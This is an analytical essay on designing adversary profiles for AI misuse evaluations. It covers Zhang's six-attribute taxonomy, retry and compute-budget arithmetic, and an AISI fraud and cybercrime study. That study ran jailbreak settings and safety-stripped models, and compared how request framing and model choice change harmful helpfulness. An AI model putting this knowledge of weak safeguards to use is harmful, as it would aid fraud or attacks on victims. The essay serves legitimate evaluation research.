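RAND designed its OC levels around people who steal a model, and its report explicitly excludes the misuse of legitimate access. Stealing a model and misusing one can require completely different skills. A trained virologist who works alone and knows nothing about hacking would rank at or below OC1, while a ransomware gang would rank at OC3, but the virologist is much closer to being able to make a biological weapon. The scale makes more sense for cyber misuse, where theft and other attacks require overlapping skills.

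Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, adapt the levels for that purpose. RAND classifies operations, so they define an OC3 actor as one who would carry out operations no higher than OC3. They then combine types of actor, target and attack into nine scenarios, from phishing by an OC1 actor to espionage by an OC5 state, and break each attack into steps taken from ATT&CK. For OC4 and OC5 actors, they often use only ATT&CK's broad tactics because these actors' specific methods are unknown or vary too much.

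To keep the list manageable, Murray and colleagues removed combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. These exclusions are reasonable when describing past attacks, but a capable model might make such a combination possible. They do test smaller jumps, for example by comparing OC3 actors' ransomware attacks on small and large companies. Still, an evaluator who removes implausible combinations before considering the model's help could miss the most important change.

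Security planners can also overestimate the attacker safely, though at some expense, because a defence strong enough for OC4 should stop OC1 too. Evaluators cannot safely do the same, because a beginner may gain far more from a model than an expert does, and testing only the expert would then miss most of the uplift. In other cases, the expert may gain more. Murray and colleagues' nine risk models, which rest on estimates from experts and simulated experts, suggest no consistent pattern of AI helping low-level or high-level attackers more. Testing several profiles is therefore safer than testing only the most capable one.

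Records of past attacks can help fill in those profiles, but only for harms that happen often enough to leave a record. ATT&CK can give an evaluator realistic steps for a network intrusion, but it has nothing comparable for biological weapons, where attacks are rare. The design basis threat is a better precedent there, since regulators have to specify a credible attacker without waiting for a long series of attacks on nuclear sites. However, an evaluator then has less evidence to check the profile against. RAND found this difficulty even in cyber security. Its experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels, and many of those with national security backgrounds said that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

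Attribution is uncertain even when someone detects misuse. Strom and colleagues advise against identifying a group from its techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones. A developer that matches misuse to ATT&CK, as Anthropic has done with banned accounts, learns what the users were trying to do but not necessarily who they were. In the Diamond Model's terms, the developer may see part of the capability and know little about the victim or the adversary. A polished request may come from an expert, or from a beginner who has copied it. If developers use such records to write adversary profiles, they should follow Caltagirone and colleagues in attaching a confidence level to each attribute, particularly skill.

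## Building an adversary profile for a language model evaluation

Security specialists wrote most existing adversary descriptions for defenders. Zhang designed a taxonomy for evaluators of language models as a master's project at Tsinghua University, and it is the most detailed scheme of its kind. It covers hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An evaluator describes an adversary by choosing one of four or five tiers for each of six attributes, from 29 tiers in all. The result is a row of six codes, such as S2 P3 C1 I2 F1 T4. An evaluator who is unsure about an attribute can give a range, such as T1–T3.

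| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI (S) | Prompts models through existing interfaces | Runs and controls their own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights, for example by further training | Redefines what the field thinks possible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | No relevant knowledge | Knows the concepts, can follow protocols | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Does the work and solves problems independently | Intuitive mastery, highly innovative |
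| Organisation (C) | One person or a cluster of up to four | About 4–12 people, informal leadership | 12–30 people with defined roles | 30–100 people under central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
| Infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Restricted resources that someone else controls | Purpose-built resources under the actor's control | Large, sustained facilities | (none) |
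| Money (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

The first two attributes separate skill with AI from skill in the harmful field. A programmer who can retrain a model but has never worked in a laboratory would be S4 and P1, while a leading virologist who has only ever used a chatbot would be S1 and P5. Both kinds of skill affect what a person can get out of a model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, can make a system more capable than the bare model and produce help that the bare model would have withheld. The same review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they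 ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

Zhang also separates infrastructure from money. Infrastructure is what the adversary can already use, and money determines what they could add. For example, a student with a key to a university laboratory can use equipment they could never afford.

### Where the boundaries come from

Zhang based four of the attributes mainly on existing theories. The technical tiers follow STIX's sophistication scale, which Zhang reworked for AI and compared with the content of AI courses. The knowledge tiers draw on Stuart Dreyfus's account of how learners become experts and Harry Collins's work on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully put into writing. They also draw on research on biological weapons programmes by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who distinguishes experts from "sub-experts", who have advanced training in a discipline but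 no practical experience of developing weapons.

Zhang based the treatment of organisation on Joshua Kilberg's model of terrorist group structure, which Kilberg applied to 254 cases from 1970 to 2007. Each tier adds one property to the tier below it, starting with leadership, followed by defined roles, central command and institutional memory.

The boundaries for money and time come from data. Zhang's main source on money is a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Other cases extend the scale in both directions. The 2010 stabbing of a British member of parliament cost at most about $75. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost about $69 million.

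Cost is a poor guide to harm, since the 11 September attacks fall in the tier that Zhang calls "moderate". The figures also mix the cost of single attacks with the running costs of organisations. The ransomware group Conti, for example, is in the fourth tier because it spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services. Zhang describes the top tier as preliminary because so few expensive operations have left usable records.

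The data on time are weaker. For physical attacks, Zhang uses a study of terrorism cases in the United States, in which only 272 of 1,360 cases had usable dates. Zhang says the middle half of planning times ran from 20 to about 95 days, but the same passage gives the quartiles as 0–20, 21–95, 96–285 and 286 or more days. By those quartiles, the middle half runs from about 20 to 285 days, and 95 days is roughly the median. Someone who chose a tier using 95 days as the upper quartile would think six months of planning was unusual, when at least a quarter of the plots took longer than nine months.

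For hacking, Zhang uses figures from the security company Mandiant on dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before being detected. The median in 2025 was 14 days, and about 42% of intruders were inside for a week or less. But dwell time starts after the break-in and depends partly on how alert the defenders are, so it is almost no help in estimating how long a hacker would spend working with a model beforehand. A group could prepare for months and lose access within a day. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources measure different phases of an operation and treats both as rough proxies, which is reasonable for setting tiers.

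### Two adversaries who look alike

Zhang works through two invented examples. The first is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, coded S2 P3 C1 I2 F1 T4. The researcher works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory but very little money, and has pursued the plan for several months. The second is a group of five criminals who want to make money quickly, coded S3 P2 C2 I3 F3 T2. They have moderate funds, purchased exploit tools and rented infrastructure, but know little about their targets.

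The researcher and the group differ on all six attributes, though many people would call both "moderately capable". Their average tiers are also close, at 2.2 for the researcher and 2.5 for the group, although Zhang does not suggest averaging them. The researcher has more knowledge and time, and the group has the advantage in the other four attributes. The researcher would mostly want a model's help with planning and logistics, while the group would want facts about its targets and particular methods of attack. A model that was good at only one of these could be dangerous if one adversary used it but of little use to the other.

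Organisations also use "moderately" to mean very different things. Amazon's safety policy gives someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking as its example of a "moderately skilled" actor. In a biological risk scheme by Rose, Moulange and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, "moderately capable groups" have hundreds of researchers with PhD-level abilities.

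Zhang's codes do not match the descriptions. Zhang is a researcher with minimal experience of AI beyond basic consumer interfaces, which fits S1, but Zhang's code is S2, for people who run their own copy of a model. The code affects which safeguards matter, because filters and account monitoring can stop someone who depends on a company's chatbot but not someone who runs an open-weight model.

The group's codes have similar problems. Zhang describes its fluency with AI as "intermediate", which is the name of tier S2, but codes it S3. Zhang codes its infrastructure I3, the tier for resources under the actor's own control, although the group rents its infrastructure. By Zhang's definitions, rented infrastructure belongs in I2 if access is restricted, and perhaps in I1, which includes commercially available computing power. The researcher's P3 is debatable too. A graduate microbiologist can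 probably solve ordinary laboratory problems alone, which suggests P4, but may know nothing about weapons.

Zhang, who designed the scheme, departs from it in both worked examples, so other users probably will too. Zhang checked the taxonomy against published criteria for a good classification, such as being concise and leaving no tier empty, but did so alone. Zhang reports no test of whether different people would give the same adversary the same codes. Several evaluators could easily test this by coding the same written descriptions separately and comparing their answers.

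Two raters would need to agree very often on each attribute to produce the same profile, because disagreements accumulate over six attributes. If they chose the same tier 80% of the time on each attribute, independently, their profiles would be identical only about 26% of the time (0.8^6). Ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, which Zhang uses as a comparison, have a similar problem. The study that Zhang cites attributed 38% of the disagreement between rating agencies to their choice of different attributes. Most of the remainder came from agencies measuring the same attribute differently, which a shared list of attributes does not prevent.

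### Choosing among 12,500 profiles

Five attributes with five tiers each and one with four allow 5^5 × 4 = 12,500 different profiles. Most descriptions of an adversary leave many of these open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from OpenAI's policy that defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. At best, this definition fixes the tier for domain knowledge and leaves 2,500 possible profiles, from a person working alone with no money and one free afternoon to an institution with its own laboratories.

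Nobody can test all 12,500 adversaries, and Zhang gives no rule for choosing among them. Many are implausible. For example, someone who works alone with less than $1,000 is unlikely to run large facilities. Ranges help a little, since a profile that spans two tiers on every attribute covers 2^6 = 64 combinations, but the evaluator still has to choose specific volunteers, tools and deadlines.

Without a rule for choosing an adversary, evaluators are likely to pick the one they already have in mind. An essay in TIME argues that this has happened in work on weapons of mass destruction, where companies concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect terrorist groups and states. It adds that tests about pandemic viruses are a poor substitute for tests about chemical weapons or explosives, because the technical steps differ.

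Evaluators could start from a well-understood profile and change one attribute at a time. That would take 24 profiles: the original, four alternatives for each of the five-tier attributes, and three for infrastructure. If the model's help barely changed between F1 and F3, later tests could ignore small differences in money. If it jumped between P2 and P3, that boundary would deserve closer study. The method would miss attributes that matter only in combination, such as money that is useless without the skill to spend it on the right equipment. Most evaluators could not afford even 24 human trials, so they would have to use cheaper tests first.

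Rose and colleagues avoid the problem by using only four types of actor. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, restates them as follows.

| Type | People and expertise | Facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately capable groups | Hundreds of researchers, PhD-level but not world-class | Sophisticated, such as a research institute or biotech company |
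| Somewhat capable groups | Tens of researchers, PhD-level in narrow fields | Possibly a university laboratory or similar |
| Highly skilled individuals | One person with postdoctoral expertise in a specific field | Limited |
| Novices | One person with less than undergraduate-level biology | Basic equipment at home |

The short list leaves out some actors, such as Zhang's graduate researcher, who has too much training to be a novice and too little to be a highly skilled individual. But Rose and colleagues, unlike Zhang, link each type of actor to the kinds of help that would matter to it. The experts behind the scheme expected a model's scientific knowledge and reasoning to help the three more skilled types considerably. They expected help with practical laboratory problems to make a significant difference to novices, highly skilled individuals and somewhat capable groups, but only a moderate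 one to the largest groups. These are hypotheses, but an evaluator could use them to decide which pairs of actor and ability to test first.

Naming types of actor does not by itself change how a model is tested. The Shanghai report lists the four types and then gives each model a single score on each benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored 45.1% on finding errors in laboratory protocols, compared with 38.4% for human experts. The score does not show how much a novice could do with the model's answers, or whether an organisation with hundreds of scientists would need those answers.

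### What goals would add to a profile

Zhang describes the researcher as ideologically committed and the group as wanting money, but the codes do not include these motives because Zhang defined the taxonomy to cover only the capacities that would help someone cause harm with AI. Security analysts usually include intent as well. *Converging Risks*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, uses a standard framework in which a threat consists of actors, intentions and capabilities. NIST's guide has separate scales for intent and targeting. In biology, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a typical chain of events that starts with someone's intention, before anyone has an idea for a biological agent or does any laboratory work.

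Motive also matters in the research that Zhang uses for the organisation attribute. Borum, Fein and Vossekuil (2012) describe lone attackers by how much help they have, how independently they make decisions, and what motivates them. Zhang adopts the first two dimensions. Zhang also cites Asal and Rethemeyer (2008) for the finding that a terrorist organisation's size and connections are linked to how many people it kills. The same study found that ideology mattered too.

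Goals affect which weapons and targets an adversary considers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) considers states unlikely to mount large-scale biological attacks in the near term, even though they have the most capacity to do so, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups are less easily put off and have attempted such attacks before. In cybercrime, a ransomware gang needs a victim who can pay, while a saboteur with the same skills and budget may choose one with no money. The two would ask a model for different information about their targets.

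A profile also needs to include the adversary's goals, because the time tier gives the length of a project but not what would make the adversary give up. Criminals who want money have good reason to abandon a well-defended company and try an easier one, while someone with a grudge against that company may keep going after many failures. Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Zhang's codes don't record motivation, although it could determine whether someone is still asking questions after the tenth failed experiment.

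An adversary's tolerance of risk affects which safeguards work. A criminal who hopes to repeat a fraud for years will worry about leaving records with an AI company. Someone who expects to die in an attack is unlikely to be deterred by the prospect of being identified later, though account monitoring might still help the police stop them in time.

An evaluator assumes a goal for the adversary by choosing a task, even if the profile leaves goals out. A sentence or two next to the codes would be enough to make that assumption visible. This note could state the outcome the adversary wants, whether another target would do, and what they would not risk to achieve it. There are sensible reasons to leave goals out of the codes. Goals are harder to observe than money or headcount, and people often have several at once. Adding a seventh attribute with only five kinds of goal would raise the number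 of profiles from 12,500 to 62,500. Researchers also cannot give volunteers a real wish to kill anyone, so a trial will always miss part of a goal's effect.

An adversary profile should also describe the actor's surroundings. Zhang's argument for starting from the actor draws on Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026), essays by members of a US–China dialogue that Brookings runs with Tsinghua University. In one essay, Qi Haotian argues that serious risk comes from a combination of what AI adds to an actor's existing skills, how fast automation can spread the harm, how hard it is to identify the culprit, links with sensitive fields such as biology, and weak governance. Qi concludes that "contextual risk" needs attention as well as "capability risk".

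Zhang, not Qi, anchors tests to the actor. Only the first item on Qi's list compares what an actor can do with and without AI. Zhang's codes leave out weak governance, which is a feature of the actor's surroundings. Two researchers could both be coded I2 even if one works in a laboratory that checks every order and the other in one that checks nothing. A model might give both the same advice, but only the second could easily act on it. Qi's argument therefore supports describing the setting as strongly as it supports describing the actor.

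### Registering a profile before the test

Zhang proposes that developers commit to their profiles before they know the results. Each company would use all six attributes to describe the adversaries it is concerned about in its frontier safety policy, the published document that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. In its report on each new model, the company would then explain how the tests took account of each attribute. An independent body would audit both documents and could keep a public registry of results and profiles, with the profiles dated before the results. The registry would also show which tiers nobody had tested. Zhang compares the registry to the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials.

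Evaluators should commit to an adversary profile early because choosing the adversary after the trials would let them influence the answer. Suppose a model gives 10 percentage points of uplift to each of five adversaries, and one small trial per adversary estimates this uplift with a standard error of 8 points. The lowest of the five estimates will average less than 1 point. A developer that reported only that trial could present the model as almost harmless without falsifying anything.

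Others have made compatible proposals for evaluations in general. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators publicly register their hypotheses, methods, decision criteria, expected performance and permitted deviations before they run a test. The checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes whether a developer registered in advance what evidence would disprove its conclusions. Adding an adversary profile to either would take little extra work.

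Registration can cover models that do not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which researchers try models and settings until one produces the result they want. The research team tested 14 models, registered the full method on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to six models released later, so nobody could have run the analysis on those six before registration. A developer, however, has access to its own model before release and could test it privately before registering a profile. An auditor would therefore need the developer's test logs as well as the registration date.

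Registration would take time that evaluators already lack. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes company teams and outside evaluators working under intense pressure to meet commercial schedules, and two audits would add to that pressure. Registration would also make evaluations less flexible. If a model had an unexpected ability that was useful to an adversary nobody had registered, the evaluator should still investigate it and report the result as exploratory. The plan has to allow this, or it will discourage evaluators from looking for such abilities.

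A public registry of untested tiers could show adversaries the gaps in a developer's testing. Zhang would remove sensitive details from the registry. For model reports, *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly recommends that the developer give such details to an independent third party, such as a government safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. This protects the information but makes it harder for outsiders to compare one developer's adversaries with another's, and allowing such comparisons was much of the reason for having a common taxonomy.

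A more basic weakness of the proposed audits is that they would check whether a company had addressed all six attributes and tested its model accordingly, but not whether it had chosen the right adversary. A company could register a beginner with no money and less than a day (S1 P1 C1 I1 F1 T1), run a careful trial and pass. Critics could at least see the choice and object to it. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by writing the description of the attacker themselves.

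## Turning a profile into a test

A profile such as S3 P2 C2 I3 F3 T2 describes an adversary, but an evaluator still has to decide what the model should attempt, with what tools, and when to stop. Zhang pairs each of the six attributes with one such decision and offers the pairs as examples for others to extend. The table below uses these pairs and adds a decision about which models the adversary can access.

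| Attribute | What it sets in the test | Weakest adversary | Strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Elicitation effort | Ordinary prompts in a chat window | Further training, automated prompt improvement, scaffolding |
| Domain knowledge | Subtasks the evaluator gives away | None | Every step the adversary could do alone |
| Money | Computing budget and number of retries | A few cheap runs | Thousands of long runs |
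| Time | Number and length of sessions | One sitting | Months of repeated sessions |
| Organisation | Division of labour | One person does everything | Specialists who hand work to each other |
| Infrastructure and access | Equipment, software and models | A public chatbot with its safeguards on | Private facilities and a model without safeguards |

### Skill, knowledge, time, organisation and access

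For an adversary with little skill in AI, an evaluator might try only prompts. For an adversary who can change a model's weights, Zhang would add further training, systematic prompt improvement and scaffolding. Either adversary should also have the tools that more skilled people have published.

The adversary's domain knowledge determines where the test should begin. Zhang suggests giving the model the results of any steps the adversary can already do, so that it doesn't fail at something the adversary wouldn't ask about. Suppose a task has four steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the whole task is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If the adversary can do the first two steps alone, the chance rises to 0.5^2, or 25%, but a test that always started from the first step would still give about 6%.

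Some existing tests are already divided into subtasks. Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, uses a version that divides them into 171 ordered subtasks with known answers. An evaluator could supply some of those answers and score the rest. But even the list of subtasks helps a beginner, because it reveals the order of the attack, so tests of beginners should use the undivided challenge.

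Zhang's advice on time concerns warm-up. A participant who needs 20 minutes to get used to unfamiliar software loses a third of a one-hour session, whereas an adversary with six months loses almost nothing. During a long project, an adversary may also be able to switch to a newer model than the one tested. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An adversary in Zhang's top time tier, with more than six months, might therefore start with one of today's open-weight models and finish with one as capable as today's best closed model. The lag could change, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in the capability of closed models.

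For organised groups, Zhang recommends several sessions in which participants divide the work. How much a group gains from extra people probably depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. It compared one long attempt by a model with several shorter attempts using the same total computing. Splitting the effort worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks where each step changes a computer system that later steps depend on. If groups of people behave similarly, five accomplices working separately would be a poor model of a gang breaking into a network, and the test would need to include roles and handovers.

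An actor's access determines which models to test and whether their safeguards should be on. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models named in the title broke into a simulated, well-secured network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards. The result therefore applies to an adversary who has got past those safeguards, or who later obtains an equally capable open-weight model. It does not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public product. Zhang asks evaluators to state which infrastructure tier their test environment represents. Evaluators should also state whether safeguards were on.

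### What retries are worth

At a success rate of p = 2%, the retry formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives about a 10% chance of at least one success in five tries and 87% in a hundred. The adversary has these chances only if they can recognise the right answer. If they can't, their chances are lower by what *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the generation-verification gap, which is the chance that at least one of k answers is right minus the chance of choosing a right one.

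The gap can be enormous. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes an imperfect checker by two rates: the share of right answers it accepts (τ) and the share of wrong answers it accepts (f). If the model is right with probability p, the chance that any one answer is both right and accepted is a = τp. The chance that the checker accepts it at all is s = τp + f(1 − p). An adversary who acts on the first answer that seems right, and gives up if none does, then succeeds with this probability:

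(a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The table applies the formula to a model that is right 2% of the time.

| The adversary's judgement | 5 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every right answer and rejects every wrong one | 10% | 87% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones | 9% | 61% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones | 7% | 16% |
| Cannot tell right from wrong | 2% | 2% |

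About 98 of every hundred answers are wrong, so an adversary who accepts one in ten wrong answers would accept roughly ten of them for every two right ones, despite seeming fairly competent. Going from five tries to a hundred raises the chance of success by 77 percentage points for a perfect judge and by about 8 for this adversary.

Experiments show the same pattern. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a small model attempt mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When the researchers used majority voting or a scoring model to choose one answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

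McFadyen and colleagues tested newer models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. Resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. Even the smaller gain depends on a generous scoring rule, which gave credit if any submission was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

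An adversary with poor judgement could ask a second model to check the answers, but this may not help much. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that an answer which fools a judge once tends to fool that judge again, and other judges too.

The simple retry formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a benchmark average can hide large differences between tasks. If a model always solves two tasks in a hundred and never solves the others, its average is 2% and retries add nothing. In one test by Brown and colleagues, a small model solved 0.02% of programming problems on the first try. If that were the chance on every problem, the formula would predict about 86% solved after 10,000 tries, but the actual figure was 7.1%. An evaluator should therefore calculate the effect of retries for each task and then average the results.

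Retries can also carry a risk that a test leaves out. AISI says that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a live network, a failed attempt may reveal the intruder. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and each failure had a 10% chance of getting the intruder shut out for good, the overall chance of success would never exceed about 17%, however many times the intruder tried.

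These calculations mean that an evaluator can't set the six choices independently. An actor with more money can make more attempts, but how useful those attempts are depends on the actor's knowledge. A hacker often finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, for example by trying a stolen password, while someone following a laboratory protocol may not discover a mistake for weeks. A hundred tries with automatic scoring might therefore be fair for the hacker but far too generous for a novice in biology.

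### How much computing an adversary can buy

Developers and evaluators usually measure a model's computing budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models released from November 2025 onwards could productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens than cyber evaluations typically allowed. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and they solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The security company Irregular found similar gains in its own tests.

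Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. In that example, each doubling adds about 5 points, and an adversary with ten times the tokens gains about 18.

The token budget has a large effect on estimates of how long a task a model can complete. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured task length by how long a skilled person would take, and estimated the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models of the time, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14.

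These large budgets cost little money. At the limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. An adversary in Zhang's lowest money tier, with just under $1,000, could pay for almost a hundred average attempts. The limit of 2.5 million tokens that AISI used in its earlier estimates gives the model fewer tokens than even that adversary could afford. Zhang warns that cheap evaluations may underestimate adversaries with moderate or high funds, but for cyber tasks the warning should also cover those with low funds.

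Irregular has proposed using cost per success to connect a test result with an adversary's budget. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, a task with a 2% success rate costs $500 per success, which fits within the lowest tier. At a 0.5% success rate, it costs $2,000, which exceeds that tier. Cost per success tends to be high when the token limit is very low, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

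The upper tiers cause a different problem because they are expensive to test. Zhang's group of five criminals has at least $50,000, enough for 5,000 average attempts. Matching that budget on each of a hundred tasks would cost an evaluator $5 million. AISI is working on ways to predict performance at high budgets from cheaper runs, which is probably the only practical solution.

Extra spending helps more on some tasks than others. When McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, scores rose by only 0.3 points. Scores on a set of medical conversations also barely changed, even with a far larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success rose with spending on Cybench, but not meaningfully on a benchmark of defensive work. There, agents often spent the money on further searches after missing the crucial detail. AISI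 suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work.

For these reasons, AISI and McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of success against budget instead of a single score. This suits actor-centred evaluation because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, the high end of the curve is informative about well-resourced actors and the low end about misuse by people with fewer resources. One set of runs could therefore serve several money tiers, if the adversaries were otherwise alike. The curve would need a date, because prices fall and $1,000 will buy more next year.

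A better-funded adversary may not need the best model. In 2024, Brown and colleagues compared five attempts by a cheap open-weight DeepSeek model with single attempts by two leading closed models on a set of software repairs. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems, while the closed models solved 24.0% and 26.7%, and it cost less than a third as much. The 29.6% figure counts a problem as solved if any of the five attempts worked, so it depends on having a reliable test for the repair.

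### The UK fraud evaluation

The tests of token budgets vary resources without describing an adversary. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, took the opposite approach and wrote three kinds of offender into an automated test. The researchers, from AISI, consulted police and policy officials and chose three crimes:

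- romance scams, in which the offender wins a victim's trust on a dating site and asks for money;
- CEO impersonation, in which the offender poses as an executive to get staff to transfer funds or share information;
- identity theft, in which the offender obtains and uses someone's personal data.

The researchers wrote a version of each crime for a non-technical individual, a technically skilled individual and an organised group that might have specialised roles. Each of the nine versions covered six stages: planning, researching the target, falsification, engaging the victim, avoiding detection and scaling up. The model received two prompts at each stage, so a full conversation had 12 prompts. They also varied whether the requests stated a criminal purpose, and tested three system-level jailbreak settings, one of which had no jailbreak.

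They ran the prompts on 14 models, two of them with their safety training removed. This gave 20,088 combinations of prompt and settings. They ran each combination five times, producing about 100,000 replies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded every reply from 1 to 6 on two scales. Actionability measures how ready the material is for use in a crime, and information access measures how far the reply goes beyond a web search.

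| Score | Actionability | Share of replies | Information access | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal or the equivalent of a basic search | 67.5% |
| 3 | A tailored draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready to use, or better | 5.6% | Detailed guidance, or better | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave limited practical help. That is fair for actionability, but the middle row for information access deserves more attention, because a quarter of the replies organised information more efficiently than a person could by hand. Whether this matters depends on the offender. A gang that researches hundreds of targets might save hours, while someone who doesn't know how to begin might gain little from a tidier summary.

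The two models without safety training were more helpful. On actionability, 22.5% of their replies scored 4 or higher, compared with 5.6% overall. On information access, 10.7% did, compared with 7.5% overall. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B Uncensored, had the highest predicted actionability score, which suggests that the scale depends heavily on whether a model is willing to help. The ratings can also be odd. The judge scored one reply as ready to use in a romance scam, even though it advised the user to be honest and not to create a fake persona.

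AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a shorter account of the study, says that high-scoring replies came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. But the two models without safety training, which produced about one reply in 15, accounted for only about a quarter of the high scores for actionability and a tenth of those for information access. The other 12 models produced the rest of the high scores. Some of those models are also open-weight, but the highest predicted score for information access belonged to Mistral Medium, which the researchers did not class as uncensored.

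Mai and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how much each factor changed the scores. A factor's span is the gap between its highest and lowest effects, measured in log-odds. Raising e to the power of the span therefore gives how many times greater the odds of a higher score are at the highest effect than at the lowest.

| Factor | Options | Span for actionability | Change in odds | Span for information access |
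|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 14 | 4.82 | 124 times | 2.98 |
| Framing of the request | 2 | 2.86 | 17 times | 3.00 |
| Type of crime | 3 | 1.92 | 7 times | 1.01 |
| Type of offender | 3 | 0.35 | 1.4 times | 0.19 |
| System-level jailbreak | 3 | 0.03 | 1.03 times | 0.04 |

Multiplying the odds by 1.4 would raise a 5.6% chance of a high actionability score to about 8%. The comparison slightly exaggerates the importance of the model, because the span from best to worst tends to be wider among 14 options than among three. If the options were equally variable, it should be about twice as wide. Halving the model's span still leaves it almost seven times as large as the offender's.

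### Whether the offender matters

These results appear to weaken the case for actor-centred evaluation. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models responded mainly to the action requested and much less to the requester's technical sophistication. If so, an evaluator could drop two of the three offender types, and with them two-thirds of the prompts, and lose very little. A developer checking refusals could also use the result, since it suggests that a list of requests needn't be repeated for every type of offender.

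The offenders existed only in the wording of the prompts, and the design removed most of the ways a real offender could affect the outcome. Every offender sent 12 prompts that the researchers had fixed in advance, so a skilled offender could not notice a mistake, ask a better question or combine the answer with something they already knew. The organised group had no members to share the work. The judge used the same scale for everyone, although a technically skilled person might finish a rough draft that a beginner would have to abandon.

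Mai and colleagues also tested every offender type with the same models and framings, so the estimated effect of the offender excludes any advantage from choosing better ones. This is the correct way to isolate the effect of the wording, but in practice offenders may differ in how well they choose a model and phrase a request. Claude Sonnet 4 had a predicted actionability score of 1.25 when the requests were openly criminal, while Llama 3.1 8B Uncensored scored 3.26 when they were not. If an unskilled offender would end up in the first situation and a skilled one in the second, the scores would differ by about two points on a six-point scale, and Mai and colleagues would attribute all of that difference to the model and the framing.

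Money and time did not vary between offenders. Mai and colleagues did vary how much reasoning some models could do before answering, and among the six models with this ability, replies that used more reasoning tokens scored higher. A better-funded offender might be able to pay for more reasoning, but every offender type received the same settings.

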